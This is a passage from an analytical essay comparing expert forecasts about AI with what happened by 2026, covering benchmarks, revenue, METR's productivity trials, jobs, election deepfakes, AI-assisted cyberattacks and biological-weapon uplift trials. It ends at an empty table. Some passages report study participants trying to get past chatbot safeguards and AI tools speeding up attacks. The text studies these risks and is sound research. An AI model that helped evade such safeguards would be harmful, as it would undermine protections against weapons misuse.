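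Distrust of company leaders probably contributed too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland recalls having to decide whether this was hyperbole, and describes a forecaster's job as partly being "a bullshit filter". He took Hassabis fairly seriously and gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. OpenAI solved one about two months after the date Hassabis had implied. Company leaders usually predict advances a little too early, so it makes sense to discount their predictions somewhat, but forecasters who ignore them entirely will be too low whenever the leaders are nearly right.

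None of this looks much like the least-drama thesis. Brysse and colleagues thought scientists tended to understate because dramatic claims embarrass them in front of colleagues, whereas the XPT rewarded accuracy and Mayland was thinking about his score. Extrapolating in a straight line and relying on long-run trends would make forecasts too low for anything that speeds up, whether or not it was frightening. Fear of sounding alarmist also probably doesn't explain the AI Digest's low forecasts on Cybench, since most of the respondents had given catastrophe a probability above 10%. A researcher might have named a late date for the Millennium problems for fear of sounding like a crank, but the survey answers don't show whether a late date came from that fear or from an honest mistake.

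Sampling bias doesn't help explain the surveys' errors either. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), surveys of this kind may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential. If that happened here, the researchers who didn't answer would have been even further off.

### How much the lean proves

A benchmark score is an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI notes that companies tune their models to do well on SWE-bench Verified, and that 5–10% of its questions are probably faulty. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, during the forecasting period, so the "+12.6 points" above compares a forecast about one version of the test with a score on another. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had run the strongest models on it. A forecaster could underestimate scores like these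 while being right about how useful AI would be. This doesn't explain the errors about mathematics, because proving an open problem is an achievement in itself.

The four AI questions in the XPT also aren't independent, because they all depended on how good language models became. One wrong belief about that would have made all four forecasts worse. If the questions were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, only about 4% of the time. If the results always rose and fell together, the four would effectively be a single question, and this would happen about 25% of the time. For the superforecasters' 9.7%, the corresponding figures are about 0.1% and 10%. The true probabilities lie between these extremes, so the experts could just have been unlucky, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' result.

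Some questions can be scored early only if forecasters were too slow. The XPT, for example, asked in which year AI would win Olympiad gold, and if AI had failed in 2025, that question would still be open. Leaving it out raises the averages to 30.0% for the experts and 12.2% for the superforecasters, so the lean doesn't depend on it. The problem is worse for Alexander's count of the 2022 survey. The earliest date those researchers gave for any milestone was 2024, so almost nothing could have been late when he counted, and "none later" is very weak evidence. The eight events they had thought less than 10% likely by then are much better evidence.

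The hardest weakness to fix is that almost all of these forecasts cover 2022 to 2026, when progress was unusually fast. A forecaster who always predicts the past average rate of progress will be too low in a boom and too high in a slump. Early AI researchers predicted human-level machines too soon, so a record beginning in 1960 would contain long runs of both overestimates and underestimates. The underestimates since 2022 could therefore be one such run rather than a permanent feature of how experts think about AI.

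Many more XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

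## Forecasts of AI's economic effects and harms compared with what happened

Since 2022 most forecasters have underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, but forecasts of AI's effects have erred in both directions. Forecasters greatly underestimated how much money AI companies would earn and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. When METR tested whether AI tools saved programmers time, the experts it consulted were much too optimistic.

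### Revenue, use and public concern

Epoch AI, Todd, and Lifland and Kokotajlo have compared several forecasts of AI's economic effects with what happened. The revenue figures below are annualised, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Quantity | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents (median) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
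| Revenue of OpenAI, end of 2025 | AI 2027 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | LEAP experts (median) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents (median) | 2% | about 0.6% |

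The AI Digest's respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet AI companies' revenue was nearly double their median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's baseline. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

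Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest's contest, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were, by contrast, too high on almost every benchmark. They were also much too low on revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. AI 2027 also overestimated progress in capabilities and underestimated revenue. Its scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have overestimated revenue, since he forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. None of this shows that anybody understated a danger, because revenue measures only what customers will pay.

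LEAP's experts forecast that AI would assist 4% of work hours in 2025. It had already assisted 4.1% in the autumn of 2024, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026), so they were in effect predicting no growth. By the spring of 2026 the share was 6.3%. The panel later forecast 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to the prediction-market question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each quarter, it will reach about 8% at the end of 2027 and 12% at the end of 2030. If it keeps rising by the same percentage, it will reach about 9% and 19%. The 2030 forecast could therefore be too high or slightly too low, depending on which kind of growth continues.

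Forecasts of the share of Americans who would name technology as the single most important problem were too high, especially among the few respondents who predicted 5% or more because they expected job losses and safety fears to spread. This question captures only part of public concern, since the majorities who told pollsters in 2026 that AI was moving too fast could all have named another problem first. Cotra, whose forecast was also somewhat too high, calls the measure awkward and would rather track how AI ranks among other issues.

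In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) found no overall bias toward forecasts that were too high or too low. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies, though that could be chance.

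The tournament seems to be only limited evidence that AI improves quickly while the rest of the world responds slowly. Open Philanthropy's analyst doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress. The computing questions included the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run simulations for other sciences, and the number of papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it, so the tournament hardly covers the years in which revenue grew rapidly.

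### Do AI tools save programmers time?

The clearest case of experts expecting too much from AI is a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025.

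The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who knew the study's design and could earn money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine learning experts 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. After finishing, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

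With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But even the low end is a slowdown, whereas the forecasters expected a speedup. Becker and colleagues think AI helped little because the developers already knew their projects very well, the projects were huge, and the AI's suggestions were unreliable (the developers accepted fewer than 44% of them). Becker and colleagues warn that programmers on small or unfamiliar projects might well have worked faster with AI.

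In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

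The experts may have been early rather than simply wrong. The developers' original forecast of 24% is well within the later interval for the returning group, which runs from 38% faster to 9% slower. If the true speed-up was near the forecasts by early 2026, the experts were off by about a year or less, much like the company leaders Todd graded.

The trial is also a reason to distrust people's own accounts of how much AI helps them. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times, because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. METR could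 see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR (2026) also estimated the gains without asking the workers, by having an AI model judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for tasks that seven METR staff did with Claude Code. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but METR treats them as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

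### Jobs and growth

In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had had no large effects on employment or economic growth. The period Amodei gave runs until 2030, and because he said only that this could happen, low unemployment then would not prove him wrong.

Other forecasters expected much smaller effects. LEAP's median expert predicted that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% under the existing trend. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that total US employment will rise by 1% by 2027, then be 0.5% lower by 2030 and 4% lower by 2035.

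In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 economists gave a 61% chance that by 2030 AI would at least be able to do coding tasks that take a person five days and help run laboratories. Yet they expected growth and employment to stay near their trends. Some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and others thought that shortages of power and chips would cause delays. The median economist expected growth of about 3.5% a year even if AI could outperform people at most things by 2030.

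These forecasts have been right so far, but that is weak evidence for them, because someone who expects mass unemployment in 2029 would also have predicted a fairly normal 2026.

The effects may also be too small to see yet. In the survey behind The FRED Blog's figures, workers reported that AI saved them 1.6% of their working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% by spring 2026. If they were right, and their employers turned all of the extra time into output, the increase would have added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which ordinary swings in the economy could easily hide. If workers exaggerated the time they saved, as the developers METR studied did, the effect was even smaller.

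Unemployment figures can also miss harm to people who have yet to start their careers, since a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on its LEAP panel expects junior hiring at the 15 largest technology companies to stay near its current low, and some panelists blame AI.

### Election deepfakes

In January 2024, at the start of a year when billions of people could vote in elections, the World Economic Forum published a survey of nearly 1,500 experts. They ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the Forum gave AI-generated fakes as one reason. That same month, a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls urging people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary.

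AI did less damage to the 2024 elections than the warnings implied. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked at 112 national elections held since the start of 2023. They found AI-enabled interference in 19, but no clear sign that it had changed a result. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation that its fact-checkers rated in 2024.

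This suggests that people who expected deepfakes to decide elections in 2024 overestimated the danger. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers can count only the fakes they find, and comparing results with polls can't detect a shift of about a point. The experts also ranked risks against each other without estimating the probability that fakes would swing an election, so there is no probability to score. The 2024 results are also a poor guide to 2026, when people making fake videos have much better tools.

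### Cyberattacks

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. On the British government's scale, that phrase means a probability of about 95% or more. This is one of the few official harm forecasts with both a date and a probability.

Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. But losses can rise for many reasons, and the NCSC's forecast was about the increase AI would cause. To check it, someone would have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without AI. The NCSC didn't say how large the increase would be, so even a small contribution from AI would make the forecast correct.

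The most visible increase came after the two years were up. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to better ones, with automated hacking software that security testers had designed for their own use. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

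This fits NCSC's follow-up forecast better than its first. In the follow-up, which covers the period to 2027, NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI-enabled tools would let a wider range of attackers break into computer systems.

Three weeks before the November announcement, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Both statements could be right if AI-assisted attacks were replacing some ordinary ones, or if victims took weeks to notice and report attacks. Either way, the forecast would probably have seemed overblown in October but not in December.

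In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on LEAP's panel expects losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. If losses kept growing as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $87 billion, so even the forecast for rapid progress implies that growth will slow. That may be sensible, since losses can't take up a growing share of people's money forever, but forecasters also underestimated AI revenue by assuming that its recent rate of growth wouldn't last.

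The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, another prediction that can be checked later.

### Why harms are harder to score

Forecasts of harm are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores, because a warning can prevent the harm it describes. Suppose a forecaster correctly judges that each of ten dangers has a 30% chance of causing serious harm if nobody acts. If governments respond by cutting each chance to 10%, on average one harm will occur instead of three, and the forecaster will appear to have overestimated the risk threefold despite having been right.

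Governments acted against some of the harms above. Within weeks of the fake Biden calls, American regulators ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's two strongest models, though no one can count the attacks this may have prevented.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating what response they assume. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues gave a figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities under business as usual, and MIT Sloan reports that the figure fell to 12% with cost-effective precautions. But only one of those scenarios will happen, so only one of the forecasts can be tested, and people may still disagree about whether the precautions taken were the ones the panel had in mind.

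The FBI's total also leaves out unreported losses, such as ransoms that companies pay quietly. Victims often can't tell whether their attacker used AI, which makes AI's share look too small. But AI's role can be overstated too, since a company that neglected its security may prefer to blame an AI attack that it claims was unstoppable.

Forecasts can also go wrong by misjudging how quickly people will use what AI can do. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Criminals also need time to adopt new tools, so a forecaster who sees that AI could automate attacks but underestimates how long attackers will take to start using it may look alarmist for two years and then look right.

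Forecasts of harm look too high when checked early because some harms are prevented, some go unreported, and people adopt the technology slowly. This accounts for part of the apparent exaggeration in past warnings about AI, but nobody yet knows how much.

LEAP's panel now gives harm forecasts precise enough to check. LEAP asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters had been the most sceptical group about AI's test scores, but they were the most pessimistic about this harm. Forecasters who assumed such an event would happen gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035.

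## Expert verdicts on AI and biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

LEAP's question about an event that kills 50 people covers many kinds of disaster, including biological attacks. Since 2023, companies, think tanks and forecasters have repeatedly judged how much AI would help somebody make a biological weapon, and several have run randomised trials to find out.

Expert verdicts concern three questions that need separate evidence: whether an AI model can do well on a written biology test, whether a person using the model can succeed in a laboratory, and whether somebody can carry out an attack. A high test score doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory, and most people who succeed in a laboratory have no wish to attack anyone. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much access to an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with other available help such as a search engine.

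### Amodei's two to three years

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that his company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in such misuse take specialised knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. According to *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), AI models at the time could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would supply all of it unless companies added safeguards, which could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large attack.

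Amodei's forecast to the senators was about AI's knowledge, and it came with a warning about attackers. It covered July 2025 to July 2026. He gave the senators only a rough summary of the study and offered them private briefings, so outsiders couldn't check the evidence he started from.

Sceptics replied that chatbots added little to what anyone could already find online. Soice and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that language models would put pathogens capable of causing a pandemic within many people's reach, including people with little laboratory experience. But they hadn't compared the chatbots' users with people who had only the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, makes this objection and adds that an attack takes more than knowledge. Without a comparison group, a study can show that a chatbot gives out dangerous information, but not that it helps more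 than a search engine.

### Two trials in early 2024

In January 2024, RAND, an American think tank, published a comparison of biological attack plans written with and without AI. It asked 15 teams of three people to play the attackers and write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. Every team had the internet, and for each scenario, two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* that the plans written with AI were not statistically significantly more workable than those written without it. The expert judges didn't consider any of the plans workable.

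A few days later, OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had been written with AI help. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". The biologists had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students' version had safeguards that some of them spent much of their time trying to get around.

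When a trial's result is not significant at the usual 5% level, either AI made no difference or the trial was too small to detect the difference it made.

RAND's trial was very small. Its main comparison had four teams for each chatbot and four teams with no chatbot, so comparing every team that used a given chatbot with every team that had none gives 16 pairings. Even if the chatbot's teams won 14 of the 16, the result wouldn't be statistically significant, because they would win at least that many by chance about 6% of the time.

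OpenAI had 25 people in each group. If their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and GPT-4 really improved them by 0.88 points, a trial of that size would produce a significant result a little less than half the time.

OpenAI also used a stricter threshold for significance, the Bonferroni correction. A researcher who runs ten separate tests of effects that don't exist has a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The correction reduces that risk by dividing the 5% among the tests, so each of the ten has to reach 0.5%. At that threshold, the real improvement of 0.88 points in the example would count as significant only about one time in seven.

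OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have needed no correction for multiple tests. Gary Marcus, usually a critic of AI hype, accused OpenAI of playing down a danger. He called the correction "extremely dubious" and considered the 0.88-point gain large. OpenAI had a reason to make the correction because it measured several outcomes on several tasks in two groups of people. But it also wrote that, in testing for danger, missing a real effect may be far worse than raising a false alarm, and its statistics guarded mainly against false alarms.

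This is one of the mechanisms that Brysse and colleagues described in climate science, where the customary demand for confidence makes real effects easier to miss. Here it probably did produce some understatement, though mostly in how the results were reported to readers. OpenAI itself wrote that GPT-4 may help experts find such information, and RAND was careful to say in its abstract that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. But RAND's press release, as quoted by Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that language models "do not increase the risk", and a forum post about the study was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*.

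Walsh raises two further problems with the trials. OpenAI gave no credit for later steps if a participant missed an early one, so a person who knew nearly everything could score about the same as a person who knew nothing. Partway through its trial, RAND added a team with a lot of experience with language models, after noticing that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The new team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams, but its members were also good at reading the scientific literature, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of skill with AI. RAND sensibly concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

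The verdicts "mild" and "not measurable" were probably about right for the models of 2023, since even the teams with AI produced plans that wouldn't have worked. But they weren't forecasts, and Mouton said at the time, according to DailyAI, that later models might close the gap that the current ones couldn't. By late 2024, researchers at RAND and Johns Hopkins University were urging governments to move faster, in RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*.

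### The virology test of 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which were meant to cover practical knowledge that is hard to look up. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the virologists who took the test, even though each answered questions in their own specialty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports what 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters said about the same test shortly before this became known. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most respondents didn't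 expect AI to do that until after 2030.

The institute then measured how well teams of virologists did on the test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper behind the announcement, gives the fivefold jump in the risk estimate as the reason. By April 2025, o3 already matched the best team. The forecasters were therefore off by at least five years about a test that models were about to pass or had already passed.

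Their two risk estimates imply that they thought this was unlikely. Someone who held both median views would put the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if AI reached the virologists' level at 1.5%. If that person gave AI more than a 20% chance of reaching that level, this scenario alone would contribute more than 0.3%. So that person must have thought it at least 80% likely that AI would fall short.

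The forecasters thought precautions could reduce the danger. They estimated a 1.25% risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to evade and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

The AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress and were mostly worried about catastrophe, gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. According to Epoch AI, a "high" rating required a model to help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models wouldn't devise truly novel threats, but they gave too little weight to the possibility that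 models would help people with basic training.

### Safeguards adopted before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It said it hadn't established that the model needed them but could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology, also as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

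In between, two RAND researchers who hadn't worked on the 2024 study, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, published a paper whose title said that contemporary AI models increase the risk of biological weapons. They argued that companies had underrated the danger by assuming that attackers need hands-on skills that can't be taught in words. RAND's published verdicts moved from "not measurably" to "increase" in about 17 months. Part of the change was due to better models, but the methods also differed. Mouton and colleagues compared people with and without AI, whereas Brent and McKelvey examined what models could tell a user and argued from past cases. The change therefore doesn't show that the 2024 trial was wrong about the models it tested.

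Critics of the companies' decisions point out that "we can't rule it out" is a very weak claim. Saying that an unproven danger can't be ruled out reverses the burden of proof, much as the UN panel's "no scientific guarantees" did. Readers who take the "high" rating as a measurement will overestimate what OpenAI found. The AI Digest's forecasters may have been wrong about how OpenAI would rate its model but right to doubt that the model gave novices much practical help.

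The companies' decisions make more sense as precautions, since a company that considers a missed danger far worse than unnecessary safeguards should add them even if the danger is unlikely. The safeguards are therefore weak evidence that the company thinks the danger is real. They do have a drawback, because filters that block dangerous questions also block some scientists who ask for good reasons.

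Companies also have a practical reason to act early. A researcher who helped to run the main laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026) that the filters probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waits for a trial to find a danger may have to delay its model or release it without protection. The same post points out that written tests used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than the experts probably couldn't help anyone very much. Once models beat the experts, the tests could no longer clearly rule out danger, and they had never been able to clearly confirm it.

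### Novices in a laboratory

The trial behind those remarks tested practical laboratory work, which the written tests left out. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory near Boston, where they tried to complete tasks like those needed to build a virus, without teachers or written instructions. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

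Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their median forecasts.

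| Who predicted | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The experts who had underestimated AI on a virology test overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Their median forecast of 27% implied that about 21 people with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 4 did.

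The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. But they expected the smallest relative gain from AI, with median forecasts implying that it would raise the success rate by a third. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all the tasks, and their best estimate of the improvement on the core tasks was also about a third, with a range from a 31% reduction to more than a doubling. The virologists mostly misjudged how well novices would do, and misjudged the effect of AI much less.

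So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result therefore does not show that there was no effect. The data are consistent with a success rate anywhere from one-quarter to 2.6 times that of the internet-only group. The median forecasts had implied a rate 2.25 times as high, which is within that range. But the forecasters had also expected a gain of 15 percentage points, and the data fit poorly with a gain of more than about 7.

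The intermediate results favour AI more consistently. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. On the core task that most people managed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly calls this a positive trend. Partial progress could matter a great deal to someone with more than eight weeks.

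The same core task is relevant to Brent and McKelvey's argument. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices taught themselves from the internet. The other core tasks were much harder than anyone had expected. Some laboratory skills seem easier to learn alone than experts believed and others harder, so the trial doesn't favor either side on this point.

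### Why tests and trials disagree

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for written problems in eight sets of biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot with only ten people, found some sign of improvement with AI but nothing statistically significant.

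Critics who say that written tests overstate AI's practical help can point to a fourfold gain on those tests and a gain of perhaps a third in the lab. One reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions, while a beginner doesn't know which question to ask and often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. On one task in Active Site's trial, people with AI requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

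By late 2026, AI developers were describing the tests in similar terms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, treats the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

However, the trials could understate the danger. In Zhang's study, AI working alone often did better than novices using AI, so the novices weren't using it as well as they could have. In Active Site's trial, two-fifths of the participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Outside a trial, people would have months to learn, and others might build tools that make the models easier to use. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

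Some features of the trial probably made the novices look more capable than they would be on their own. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and simplified some tasks. The novices never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

The trial was also out of date by the time it was published, because four new leading models came out while it was running and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. METR's post suggests running such trials about every six months, and describes a shortage of people who can run them as a bigger obstacle than the cost, which was $1.9 million.

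### Stronger models and more skilled users

No one seems to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models. Respondents who had seen the original result expected little change, with a median forecast that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI test scores, but they had just greatly overestimated novices' success in this trial, so it is unclear from their record whether these forecasts should be adjusted up or down.

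The newer evidence comes from company trials in which experts write plans. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, biologists with doctorates who had AI did about twice as well on a planning task as those with only the internet. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in the same way in 2026, experts with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those without earned 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans weren't fully workable.

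In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained about 9 points out of 100, and in this trial they gained 27. The tasks and marking differed, so the comparison is rough, but the rise is big enough that "mild", the 2024 verdict, is no longer a safe description. Anthropic ran its own trials, so Walsh's reservation about company studies applies to them. People will suspect a conflict of interest, but independent researchers usually can't get access to unreleased models.

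Experts matter because they start much closer to success than novices do. A trained biologist may need help with only one or two steps, while a novice may still fail even with a great deal of help from AI. There seems to be no published trial of experts working with AI in a laboratory. According to METR's post, this is partly because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure, and the research itself could be dangerous.

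### Warnings in the autumn of 2026

Warnings grew louder in September and October 2026. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help to "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). In October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* also reported tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which models answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

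These statements don't contradict the laboratory trial. "Could change" is compatible with almost any probability, and the institute found the same gap between answering questions and finishing the work as Active Site had found in novices a year earlier.

In September, Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them although no law required it to, as Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report*. Much legitimate research could also support a weapon, so the cases don't establish that anyone intended harm. But they do suggest that the people to watch may already have laboratory skills, a group that no public hands-on trial has tested.

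Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues for building several layers of defence before anyone proves that AI can help make a biological weapon, because the proof might be an attack. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports, however, that quite a few scientists consider the existing measures sufficient. The two sides may not disagree much about what AI can do, since someone can accept every test score in the record and still not be alarmed if they think that suppliers' checks and the difficulty of laboratory work will stop most attackers.

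### Which way the experts erred

| Verdict or forecast | What happened | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
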